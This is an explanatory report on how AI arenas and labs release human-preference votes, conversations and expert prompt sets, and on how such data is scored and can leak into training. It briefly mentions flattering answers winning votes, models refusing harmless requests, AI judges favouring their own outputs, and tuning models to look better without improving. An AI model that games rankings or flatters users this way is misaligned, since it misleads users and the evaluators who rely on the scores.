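# Public release of human-preference votes and prompt sets from AI evaluation

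## How people's votes on AI answers become data

An AI arena is a public website where a visitor sends one prompt to two unnamed AI models, reads both answers and votes for the better one. The site uses many such votes to rank the models. Arenas are one source of preference data, which records which of two or more answers a person judged better. AI companies and independent evaluators also collect such judgements, and they write or gather prompt sets, which are fixed collections of prompts for testing models. Some of this material is public, but much of it is not. People disagree about how much the owners should release, and in what form, because the same file that lets an outsider check a ranking can also help a developer raise a model's position in it.

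The best-known arena opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project of LMSYS, a group at UC Berkeley. It later took the name LMArena, became a company, and now calls itself Arena, though its publications from 2025 still use the name LMArena. By its own count, Arena has more than 10 million monthly users, who have cast over 82 million votes. According to its *FAQ*, the company earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other firms.

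Most tests of AI models use set questions with known answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that describes the site's method, that such tests leave out open-ended requests and leak into training data over time, and that many real tasks have no single right answer. An arena has no answer key and lets the person who asked the question judge the answers. A vote therefore measures what one user liked, and nobody checks whether the winning answer was true.

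### A battle, step by step

A battle is one such comparison, with its prompt, two answers and vote. The site sets no questions, so the user types a prompt into an empty text box, such as a request for a resignation letter. The site picks two models, sends both the same text and shows their answers side by side under neutral labels. The user can vote at once or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The user can vote for either side, and Chiang and colleagues describe two other buttons, "tie" and "both are bad". The site shows the models' names immediately after the vote.

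The ranking excludes votes that a user casts after seeing the models' names. It also excludes votes from a separate mode where the user chooses which two models to compare.

Arena selects new and leading models more often than others, and its ranking calculation reweights the votes to compensate. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least a fifth of battles involve only such models. The rest can include unreleased models under code names.

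If the user then continues the conversation, the site picks two new models for the next prompt. Both receive the winning answer from the previous round as context. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each model instead receives the earlier answer from its own side of the screen. So a user who says "make it shorter" may be judging how well a model edits a letter that another model wrote.

Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records an experiment that turned 10% of these chats into battles. The resulting votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena estimates both biases and corrects for them. It also discards votes where an answer revealed the model's identity and votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous. Anyone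 recomputing a ranking from recent votes would need to know which type of chat each vote came from and which votes Arena had already removed.

### What one record holds

In 2025 LMArena released about 140,000 votes with the conversations attached. Each row of the dataset is one vote. The table lists the main fields, with an invented example for the user who wanted a shorter letter.

| Field | What it holds | Invented example |
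|---|---|---|
| id | A unique code for the vote | one code |
| evaluation_session_id | A code shared by all votes in one continuous conversation | same code as the previous vote |
| evaluation_order | The position of this vote within the session | 2 |
| model_a, model_b | The two models | two model names |
| winner | model_a, model_b, tie or both_bad | model_b |
| conversation_a, conversation_b | The exchange with each model in this round | "Make it shorter", with each model's letter |
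| full_conversation | All rounds so far, including earlier answers | the first request and its answer, then this round |
| conv_metadata | Counts of length and formatting | A: 310 tokens, six list items; B: 140 tokens, none |
| category_tag | Labels such as maths, creative writing, hard prompt | creative writing |
| is_code | Whether the conversation involves code | no |

(A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one.)

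The session fields matter for comparing models and for counting votes. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, but the longest session ran to 118 votes. LMArena found that every model in Google's Gemini family did worse in later rounds than in first rounds, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. The drop for two Gemini models was smaller when the earlier text they were given came from another Gemini model. Nobody outside LMArena could have seen this without the session fields. LMArena takes one vote per session when it describes what its users ask about, so that a visitor who votes many times in a session does not count more than others. It counts every vote for the leaderboard.

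The category tags call for some caution because another AI model assigns them. When LMArena switched its labelling model, the share of prompts tagged as instruction following fell sharply, mostly because the new model applied the tag more strictly. A researcher who treated the tags as facts about users would have mistaken most of the drop for a change in user behaviour.

The winner field records which button the user pressed but doesn't assign it a score. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. "Both bad" is harder to score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a repackaging of the release for research on measurement, scores it as 0, the same as a loss. It could also be treated as a tie, since the user preferred neither answer. Because the record keeps the raw label, outsiders can try both methods.

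None of the listed fields holds a reason for the vote. If there was one, a reader has to infer it from the text.

### From votes to scores

The simplest ranking would list each model's share of wins. But a model that mostly meets weak opponents will win often, so win shares mislead unless every model faces similar opposition. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

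P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

When two strengths are equal, the probability is one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the two strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change it.

The strengths can't be observed directly, so a computer estimates them from the recorded results. The formula assigns each result a probability under any candidate set of strengths, and the computer searches for the set that makes the results most probable (statisticians call this maximum likelihood). *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes the convention for ties, which is to split a tied battle into two rows of half weight, one for each side.

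Leaderboards do not print raw strengths. They multiply them by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and add a constant, which gives numbers that resemble chess ratings. On that scale the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's score minus B's. Take a gap of 100 points. Then 100/400 is 0.25, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, and 1/1.562 is about 0.64. A model that leads by 100 points should win about 64% of its battles against the other, with each tie counting as half a win. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or about 91%. For a current case, *DSArena* (2026), an arena for AI agents that do data science, puts Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol by 133.1 points, which is odds of about 2.15 to 1, or 68%.

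The same arithmetic links models that were never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200, and the rating formula predicts that A will beat C about 76% of the time. This is a strong assumption, since people's actual preferences may not add up this way, and researchers have used released votes to test it.

The constant is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Arena sets the constant by fixing the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points. Scores from calculations that fix the scale differently cannot be compared directly.

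The site's opening post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), used Elo ratings. Elo, the chess rating system, updates a player's score after each game and so gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for people because they improve and decline. The December update to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the site switched to Bradley–Terry because most models stay the same once released and the site has the full history of votes, so the order of the battles should not matter.

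Every score also has a margin of error, which at the top of a leaderboard is often larger than the gaps between models. LMArena's public ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, includes a worked example on the 140,000 votes. In it, OpenAI's o3 scores 1079.4 and a version of ChatGPT-4o scores 1078.1, so either is about equally likely to win a vote between them. The 95% interval for o3 runs from 1072.9 to 1085.9. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst places that the intervals allow. Among the ten models in the example, o3 is nominally fourth, but its rank spread would run from second to ninth.

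### Four kinds of release

An operator with a database of battles can publish it at several levels of detail. The least detailed option is to release the scores without the votes behind them. Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards, with dates and categories, which shows that the average score of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. Readers can also count how many of the ranked models are open, or check when a company took the lead. However, they cannot recalculate the scores or test a ranking they doubt, because many different patterns of votes would produce the same score.

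A vote log lists which models were compared and which won, without the text of the conversations. LMSYS published one in its first week, covering 4,700 votes, and withheld the conversations because of concerns about privacy and toxic content. Such a log is enough to compute a new ranking. The example code that LMArena published with its ranking software reads only three columns (model_a, model_b and winner). With those, an outsider can drop the ties, remove one model to see whether the others change places, or compare predicted win rates with actual ones. If the operator adds counts of length and formatting, the outsider can also estimate, without the text, how much long or heavily formatted answers attract votes, a technique known as style control. I don't think these analyses fully explain the votes, but they cover much of what critics of arenas ask about.

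Operators release vote logs more readily than the text of prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, used 1.9 million public battles without prompts and 100,000 with them.

A conversation release adds the prompts and answers to the votes, as the 140,000-vote file does. Researchers need the text to study why people voted as they did, including whether the winner was correct, whether it flattered the user, and whether the loser refused a harmless request. In *VisionArena*, for example, a release of 230,000 conversations about images, style strongly influenced votes on open-ended requests such as captions and humour, and some models owed their good results in those categories to it. Text also lets ordinary readers judge the answers for themselves. In April 2025, after a dispute over a Llama 4 model that Meta had customised for human preference,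 the site published more than 2,000 battles so that people could read the answers that had won, which a corrected score alone would not have let them do. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the site's statement.

Some releases contain only part of the record. Arena's FAQ describes its available data as prompt text, outcomes and model pairings, without full conversation logs, which is less than the 140,000-vote file contains. Prompts with outcomes show which subjects a model does well on but not what it wrote. LMSYS-Chat-1M, an earlier release from the same group, has conversations but no votes, and Chiang and colleagues note that this makes it unsuitable for direct use in ranking studies.

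The other releases record past comparisons, whereas a prompt set lets outsiders run new ones on models that did not exist when the set came out. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page describes a typical case, in which GPT-4 acts as judge and compares each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of an older GPT-4 version. Anyone can repeat the test cheaply, but it measures the judge's preferences, and only human votes can show how well those match human preferences.

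### What a release can give away

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out. Training on the test distribution is milder, because the training data resembles the test but does not contain its exact items. Contamination is like seeing tomorrow's exam paper, while training on the test distribution is like practicing on past papers.

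Preference data has no answer key to leak, because a vote records that one user preferred one answer to another. A model that memorised the whole exchange would gain little unless somebody sent the same prompt again. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that prompts in the 140,000-vote release almost never recur across different pairs of models, and LMArena says that around 70% of prompts each month are fresh.

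Prompts on LMArena can be new and still predictable. The released conversations show what visitors ask, in which languages and how hard the requests are, along with two answers to each prompt and which one won. A developer can train a model on those prompts and use the winning answers as examples of the length, tone and layout that voters like. LMArena's conclusion that models "can't memorize a test" seems broadly right, but it does not follow that no model can predict and plan for what it will face, as LMArena also says. In the same post, LMArena lists what companies learn from testing on the site, including which phrasing sounds more helpful and what tone feels more human. Singh and colleagues found that training on arena data brought large gains on a test built from arena prompts.

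It is harder to say whether such gains are illegitimate than it is with a leaked exam. The prompts are requests from real people, and a model trained on them may serve those people better. Training may instead make its answers look better without improving them, and a ranking alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

The risk depends heavily on what is released. Scores and bare vote logs reveal almost nothing about what users ask. Conversation releases reveal the most about users' requests and tastes. Prompt sets are open to contamination in the strict sense, because the next model will be tested on exactly those items. This is true even without reference answers, since a developer can tune a model's responses to 500 known prompts until the judge prefers them. Training can also become contamination in this sense after the fact. A developer who trains on released battles has trained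 on the live site's test distribution, and if an evaluator later builds a prompt set from those battles, the model's training data already contains the test.

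## What arenas have published

Arena has published data since its first week. Most of its public votes are in a log that contains no text and ends in August 2024. The newest publicly available votes date from 25 July 2025. The French government runs a much smaller arena, compar:IA, which publishes almost everything it collects.

The table lists Arena's main releases, including those published under its earlier names, LMSYS and LMArena. The exact counts come from *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a statistical study of votes between closely related models.

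| Release | Published | Votes | Text | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33K conversations | July 2023 | 33,000 | Yes | 20 models, April to June 2023 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | September 2023 | None | Yes | One million chats with 25 models, April to August 2023 |
| 55k preference set | May 2024 | 55,000 | Yes | More than 60 models |
| Vote log | August 2024 | 1,799,991 | No | 129 models, April 2023 to August 2024 |
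| 100k preference set | 2024 | 106,134 | Yes | June to August 2024 |
| VisionArena | December 2024 | 30,000 | Yes, with images | A further 200,000 chats have no votes |
| Web-development set | Early 2025 | 10,000 | Yes | 10 models that build web pages |
| Search Arena | Spring 2025 | 12,000 | Yes | 24,000 interactions with models that search the web |
| 140k preference set | July 2025 | 135,634 | Yes | 53 models, 17 April to 25 July 2025 |
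| Leaderboard history | April 2026 | None | No | Scores from 10 arenas since May 2023 |

### Votes on text answers

Chatbot Arena had collected about 53,000 votes three months after it opened. LMSYS published 33,000 of them, roughly six in ten, with the full conversations in its *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*. Later conversation releases have all covered a much smaller share of the votes.

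Each record in the 33K set contains the two models' names, the conversation with each, the vote, the time, the language and labels for offensive content. It also has an anonymous user code, so researchers can check whether a few people cast a large share of the votes. LMArena's list of the main fields in the 140k set includes no user code, only a session code, which can't link two visits by the same person.

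At the time, few outsiders had access to data like this. LMSYS cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on human preference data for its Llama 2 model, and noted that Meta had not released the data. LMSYS hoped people would use its own dataset to train better models, among other uses, but warned against training chatbots on the offensive conversations without filtering them.

LMSYS-Chat-1M followed in September 2023. It is by far the largest release of conversations, but it has no votes. In April 2025, LMArena's *two year celebration* (2025) counted 1.5 million prompts released for open research, of which about a million presumably came from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

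LMSYS prepared the 55k set for a contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Entrants tried to predict which answer each user had preferred.

In the early years LMSYS also released vote logs as the leaderboard grew. In May 2024, LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* pointed readers to an updated log that tagged repeated prompts, so that anyone could recompute the ranking with or without them. The version with 14 August 2024 in its file name has 1,799,991 votes. Singh and colleagues reported 1.9 million public battles without prompts. The August count may be lower because that file is a cleaned version.

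That log is still the main resource for anyone who needs a lot of votes. Bakshi and colleagues used it as their principal dataset in November 2026, when every model in it was more than two years old. They had good reason to accept such old models, because a study of particular match-ups needs enough votes for each pair of models, while a ranking needs only enough for each model. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models. The 53 models in the 140k set form 1,378 pairs, averaging about 98 votes each, ties included. In the August 2024 log, 2,650 pairs have at least 50 votes that are not ties, and one of those pairs, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, has 7,797.

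The 100k set has the text that the log lacks, but it covers June to August 2024, which overlaps the log's last months. Anyone who pools the two files will count some votes twice.

### The 140k set

The last large release covers votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025. On 27 May, LMArena launched a new website that added follow-up rounds after a vote, so the file mixes votes collected under two designs. A researcher who compares a model's results in April and July has to separate the effect of the new site from changes in the model's opponents or in users' tastes.

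Prompts from the new site were in over 100 languages, and slightly more than half were in English. About a third qualified for LMArena's "hard prompts" category.

Sources report different sizes for this release. LMArena announced 140,000 conversations, Bakshi and colleagues report 135,634 votes, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists 128,287 items. Different rules for cleaning the file probably explain most of the gap. The differences are too small to matter for most purposes, but two studies of "the 140k set" may not have used the same rows.

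Stanford AIMS Lab lists the licence as CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that permits any use, including commercial use, with credit to the source. But an arena record has several authors. A visitor wrote the prompt and cast the vote, and two companies' models wrote the answers. For the 33K set, LMSYS told users to follow each model's own terms when they used its answers directly. Many AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. A developer who trains on the prompts and votes therefore takes less legal risk than one who trains on the winning answers, even when the same file contains all of them.

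### Vision, web development, search and images

Arena's specialist sets are smaller than its text releases. In VisionArena, only about 30,000 of the 230,000 conversations are battles with votes. The rest show what people ask about pictures but lack the votes needed to rank models. The web-development set covers about 10,000 battles in which two models each built a web page or small application and the user compared the results.

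Search Arena has the most detailed records. In *Search Arena*, a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied models that search the web and cite pages in their answers. Earlier datasets for such systems consisted mostly of single factual questions with fixed wording. In Search Arena, users asked their own questions, often over several turns, and compared two systems' answers. The full dataset has more than 24,000 of these paired interactions, but users voted in only about half. The data's collection page, LMArena's *SearchArena* (2025), also lists a 7,000-row first version from April 2025.

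The main finding was that the number of citations in an answer and the kinds of source it cited influenced the votes, even when the cited content did not directly support the claims beside it. Users seem to have treated citations as a sign of reliability without checking them, which is understandable in a quick comparison. Researchers could have discovered the effect of the number of citations by counting them, but they needed the answers and the cited material to discover that people reward citations that don't support the text.

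Miroyan and colleagues also tested search models in ordinary chat and ordinary models on questions that called for searching. Web search did not worsen performance in ordinary chat and may have improved it. Models that relied only on what they had learned in training did significantly worse in the search setting.

Arena's newest release of user text, Arena-T2I-Hard from 2026, is a set of 310 difficult prompts that people had typed into the image arena. It contains no votes. According to its page on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models, each prompt comes with a checklist of yes/no questions about the finished picture, about 45 per prompt on average. Some questions depend on others. For a prompt about a warrior with arrows, a picture with no warrior scores zero on whether there is a warrior and also on whether the warrior is holding arrows. The prompts and checklists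 carry the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse.

Arena has also published small batches of battles for individual models. LMArena's Hugging Face page lists a viewer for battles involving OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, last updated in July 2024. It also lists a viewer for the Llama 4 battles, which the site released after the dispute with Meta, as Willison recorded.

The leaderboard history, which Arena released on 2 April 2026, is broader than any of these sets but has no individual votes. Its 14 parts include two each for text, vision, search and documents, one with style control and one without, so readers can see which models lose places under style control. The other six parts each cover one arena in web development, images or video. Arena appears to have published nothing more detailed than these scores for video.

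### compar:IA

France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate created compar:IA because French makes up a tiny part of the data behind most AI models. French accounted for 0.16% of Llama 2's training text, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). The project began with the question of how to make French data available for training while respecting copyright. Training was therefore a purpose of compar:IA from the start, whereas evaluators mainly worry about training as a side effect of releasing their data.

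The site opened in October 2024. Visitors don't need an account, and they tick a box to consent to reuse of their data. Battles work much as they do on Arena, but users can also react to individual messages. After the vote, the site shows an estimate of the electricity each answer used. By 7 February 2026, the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and more than 250,000 votes. It offered 104 models, 29 of them proprietary. About 89% of the material was in French.

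The government publishes three linked datasets, for conversations, votes and reactions. It releases new data continuously, leaving out the roughly 5% of conversations in which an automated filter finds personal information. On 19 January, compar:IA (2026) released a version with nearly 400,000 paired conversations. This is consistent with the count of 600,000 prompts, since one conversation can contain several prompts.

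compar:IA has published well over half as many votes with text as Arena, though it is a far smaller site. A filter that removes 5% of conversations would leave about 240,000 of compar:IA's votes, if it removes votes at the same rate. Arena has released roughly 380,000 votes with text, counting every set in the table without subtracting overlaps. compar:IA had recorded about 300,000 unique visitors in total, while Arena reports more than 10 million every month.

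The continuous schedule also makes compar:IA's own ranking easier to check, because outsiders have nearly all the records behind it. Since November 2025 the site has published a leaderboard, updated weekly, that applies a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reactions. Termignon and colleagues present this ranking as exploratory and educational, because it depends on who visits and what they ask. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and science, technology and education together make up about 32% of the topics. A national digital-skills platform expected to bring more than 1.5 million students to the site in 2026. The votes may therefore reflect the tastes of French students more than those of French users in general.

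The data carry Etalab 2.0, the standard open licence for French government data. However, answers from proprietary models and some open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) are available only for analysis and evaluation, not for training. On Hugging Face, users have to request the files, and 778 people had done so. The French government's data portal offers them without a request.

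There is little evidence about what those people did with the data. The team sent them a survey in October 2025 and got 25 replies. About a third said they had used the data mostly for training models, a quarter for research and a fifth for evaluation. These shares are rough because so few people replied, and companies that train on the data may have been the least likely to answer.

### Other arenas, and the loss of Yupp

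Several specialised arenas also publish judgements. SciArena covers questions about scientific literature, BigCodeArena covers programs that users can run, and Pick-a-Pic covers generated images. RoboArena, an arena for models that control robots, has two public datasets on Hugging Face, one with a date from early 2026 in its name. Most of these projects come from universities and research groups, which normally produce datasets as part of their work. Termignon and colleagues note that release policies differ and most arenas release only a subset of what they collect.

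The votes from Yupp, a commercial arena, may be gone. Yupp opened to the public in June 2025 and gave people free access to more than 500 models. Users earned credits by saying which answers they preferred, and the company planned to sell AI developers evaluation services based on this activity. According to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), Yupp attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying laboratories, but not enough business to continue, and it announced its closure on 31 March 2026.

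Yupp's users had about two weeks to save their own records. Telecomlive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why* reports that the site would stay up until 15 April so that users could view their chats and download their data. Each download preserves only one user's history, while a ranking needs the pooled votes of thousands of users. There appears to be no public archive of all of Yupp's votes, though the company may still hold them or may have sold them. compar:IA keeps copies of its data on two separate websites, so its published votes would probably remain available if the arena closed.

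### How much of Arena's data is public

In a letter of 29 June 2026, *$100M in eight months*, Arena chief executive Angelopoulos reported a company total of more than 82 million votes and more than 700 million conversations.

The August 2024 log and the 140k set don't overlap, and together they contain 1,935,625 votes, or 2.4% of the 82 million votes. Adding every other set in the table, assuming none of them repeats votes from the log, would raise the share to 2.7%. The share is under 0.5% for votes with text, and lower still for conversations. The 1.5 million prompts that LMArena had released by April 2025, plus the later search and 140k sets, amount to about 0.25% of the 700 million conversations.

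The total of 82 million should be treated with some caution because it doesn't fit easily with Arena's earlier numbers. Arena reported more than 3 million votes in April 2025. In February 2026, it introduced Max, a tool that sends each prompt to the model most likely to answer it well, and said more than 5 million votes powered it. If the 5 million and 82 million figures counted the same thing, the total grew sixteenfold in under five months.

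A site with 10 million monthly users could grow that much, but the two numbers more likely cover different things. Max may be based on text votes alone, while the June total covers the whole platform. Arena also has many image votes, and reported in October 2026 that it had trained image models on 5 million of them. If Arena had only about 5 million text votes in February 2026, nearly 40% of them were public. The company could clear this up by publishing a vote count for each arena and month, which would reveal nothing about anyone's prompts.

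In April 2025, when Arena claimed just over 3 million votes, the August 2024 log alone contained up to 60% of them. Since then Arena has released one large set of votes, which covers 14 weeks. It announced no newer set in the research posts it listed between November 2025 and 12 November 2026, though those posts include the leaderboard history, the company's ranking software and several studies based on its own data.

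As of December 2026, no public Arena vote is more recent than 25 July 2025, so the public votes include no model released since then. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 among the best performers in an October 2026 study of 90,000 agent sessions. Outsiders can look up Arena's scores for models of that generation but cannot recompute them. Researchers who need votes on models from 2026 would do better to start with compar:IA, if its mostly French prompts suit their question.

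## What labs and evaluators have published, and the expert prompt sets

AI labs collect human comparisons of chatbot answers, as arenas do, but they pay the people who judge and mostly want the data for training. A lab first uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given answer to a prompt. The lab then trains its chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Good comparisons improve the lab's product, so labs have a strong reason to keep them private.

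### Comparisons released for training

Two early sets of human judgements are still on OpenAI's Hugging Face page. One has 194,000 rows of judgements of summaries. The other has 19,600 comparisons of answers from WebGPT, a model that searched the web before answering. OpenAI last updated the first in January 2023 and the second in December 2022, and has mostly added tests since then.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset dates from April 2022. HH stands for helpful and harmless, the two qualities people judged. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 people. The records do not show who made each choice, and only one person judged each prompt. Outsiders can train a reward model on the data but can't check whether two people would have agreed.

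These first sets now look weak as training data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, blame simple prompts, answers from a few weak models and light checks on the people judging. Two later sets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from late 2023, avoided the last problem by using GPT-4 instead of people to choose the better answer. It is therefore worth checking whose preferences a public set of "preference data" records. GPT-4 picks the better answer 86% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of such judges, and a reward model trained on its choices inherits its mistakes.

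### HelpSteer3 and Community Alignment

The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes the HelpSteer series, which kept human judges. HelpSteer3-Preference, from March 2025, has 40,476 samples, more than four times as many as the previous version. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited over 6,400 annotators, who needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. Three to five people read each pair of answers, rated how much better one was than the other, and justified the rating in a sentence or two.

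NVIDIA then removed much of this. It dropped every sample where even one annotator thought neither answer was valid. For the rest, it kept the three ratings closest to each other, and dropped the sample if those three still differed widely. Agreement in the published file is very high, at 0.89 where 1 is perfect, partly because of this filtering. The file suits people who want to train a reward model on clear examples, but it understates how often specialists disagree.

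The ratings also differ by contractor. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer "better", while Translated's more often rated the two answers as close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be more decisive, but Translated's prompts may also have been easier.

All the answers in HelpSteer3 come from 17 models whose terms allow commercial use, so developers can train on the whole file without the legal doubt they would face with winning answers from an arena. That restriction excludes answers from ChatGPT and Claude, so the file is little help for checking a ranking of leading models.

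Meta built its Community Alignment set to capture disagreement. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Meta paid participants $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They chose the best of four answers each time and explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so outsiders can measure how much people differ over the same answers.

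Zhang and colleagues also changed how they generated the four answers, because people can vote only for answers they are shown. For example, some people would prefer a reply that draws on faith when someone writes about struggling with a loss, but they can't vote for one if every model gives secular advice. When the researchers drew four answers independently from a model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked the model to write four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Arena data has the same limitation, since users see only two answers, each in its model's usual manner.

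The main academic predecessor, PRISM, has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people, who talked about values and controversial subjects with 21 models. Like Community Alignment, it records who made each choice. But the median participant had six conversations, compared with 26 in Meta's set, so PRISM has less data on each person's tastes.

Outside researchers have used Meta's set to test a common worry about preference data, that people reward answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined English prompts in which the user made a claim. The chosen answer was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7%, a negligible difference. Paid annotators who have to pass attention checks may be less swayed by agreement than ordinary users, so the result doesn't show that arena votes are free of this bias.

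### Selecting expert prompts from user traffic

Once good models all handle ordinary requests well, evaluators can no longer use those requests to tell the models apart. They then look for prompts that require specialist knowledge, which they can select from an existing site's traffic or pay specialists to write.

Arena-Hard-Auto, the 500-prompt test mentioned earlier, shows how selection works. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe BenchBuilder, the automated pipeline that chose its prompts:

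1. Start with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Remove duplicates, conversations with several rounds and anything not in English.
2. Turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group prompts with similar numbers. This gave 4,000 topics.
3. Ask GPT-4 Turbo how many of seven qualities each prompt has. They are specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
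4. Discard prompts with fewer than six qualities, and whole topics that average below five. More than 500 topics remained.
5. Pick 250 topics at random and take two prompts from each.

The third step cost about $500. Li and colleagues put the cost of GPQA, about 500 science questions written by specialists, at over $120,000. BenchBuilder doesn't need experts to work, and it doesn't check whether the people who typed the prompts were experts. The released prompts are uneven. One is a question about how to get the Cartesian product of two arrays in JAX, a programming library, which is specific but not very difficult. Another is a question about how to track a medical test result over time, but it is filed under the topic "JPEG Compression Fundamentals".

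Even so, the set works well as a test. Li and colleagues propose two main measures of quality. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Confident agreement compares the test's ranking with the arena's by averaging a score over all model pairs. A pair scores 1 if both rankings clearly separate the two models in the same order, −1 if they do so in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking does not clearly separate them.

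| Test | Prompts | Cost per model | Separability | Confident agreement with the arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | $20 | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 800 | $10 | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| MT-bench | 160 | $10 | 22.6% | 26.6% |

These figures are based on 20 models from early 2024, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo down to much weaker ones such as Vicuna-33B. The comparison between tests is fair because all three used the same models. But models that differ this much in ability are easy to separate, so the percentages would probably be lower for ten of today's leading models.

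The pipeline can also produce a test that agrees with the arena when the prompts come from elsewhere. Li and colleagues ran it on 150,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and got 88.6% confident agreement, compared with 36.4% for 250 WildChat prompts chosen at random. Most of the benefit therefore comes from how the prompts are selected rather than from the use of arena prompts, and anyone with a large public collection of conversations can repeat the selection.

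The judge is a weaker point. GPT-4 Turbo both selected the prompts and judged the answers, and Li and colleagues found that it ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did, and Anthropic's lower. Combining its judgments with those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the bias. The problem has continued since then. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do.

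### Arena Expert

On 5 November 2025, Arena added Arena Expert, a ranking based only on expert prompts. It covers 5.5% of all prompts, far fewer than the older "hard prompts" category. The ranking is still based on human judgments, the votes users cast on those prompts.

Arena has described its expert category in different ways. According to its changelog, Arena identifies expert prompts from the text itself, by their depth of reasoning and specificity. Its help page instead attributes the prompts to "expert contributors", and LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* (December 2025) refers to "expert users". The changelog's account is the most specific and probably the most accurate. If so, an "expert" vote comes from someone who wrote a demanding prompt, whether that person is a surgeon or a student who pasted in an exam question.

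A user's profession, and not only the prompt's topic, seems to affect which models they prefer. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found this in a study of more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 battles from Showdown, Scale AI's arena. Arena sorts prompts into eight occupational rankings, such as medicine and law, but labels based on a prompt's text can't fully capture the effect of the user's profession.

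Expert prompts separate the models more than general prompts do. In the December analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were nearly tied on general prompts, at 1460 and 1465, but Opus 4.5 led by 105 points on expert prompts, enough to win about 65% of battles between them. Expert prompts make up only 5.5% of all prompts, so if votes are distributed in the same way, the margins of error should be roughly four times as wide as those of the full ranking. Some of the extra spread could be noise, but a 105-point gap is too large to dismiss as noise.

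Outsiders could judge the label if they could read the prompts. The December analysis covers 139 models but includes no prompts and doesn't mention releasing any. A dataset named arena-expert-5k may contain some of them. Even a few hundred prompts, with the reasons for each label, would show whether the category identifies specialist work or merely long and technical wording.

### Commissioning expert prompts

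Evaluators that commission prompts can check the writers' qualifications, but they define "expert" quite differently. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional work in 44 occupations, from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. It set a high standard for its writers, requiring at least four years' experience and a strong record of promotion. The writers averaged 14 years' experience and based the tasks on work they had done. One accounting task is to work out the profit and loss of a music tour. The average task would take a professional seven hours and went through about five human reviews before OpenAI accepted it.

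The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation, after removing details that could identify the writers, and kept the rest private. The published tasks consist of prompts and the files needed to do the work, such as spreadsheets and drawings.

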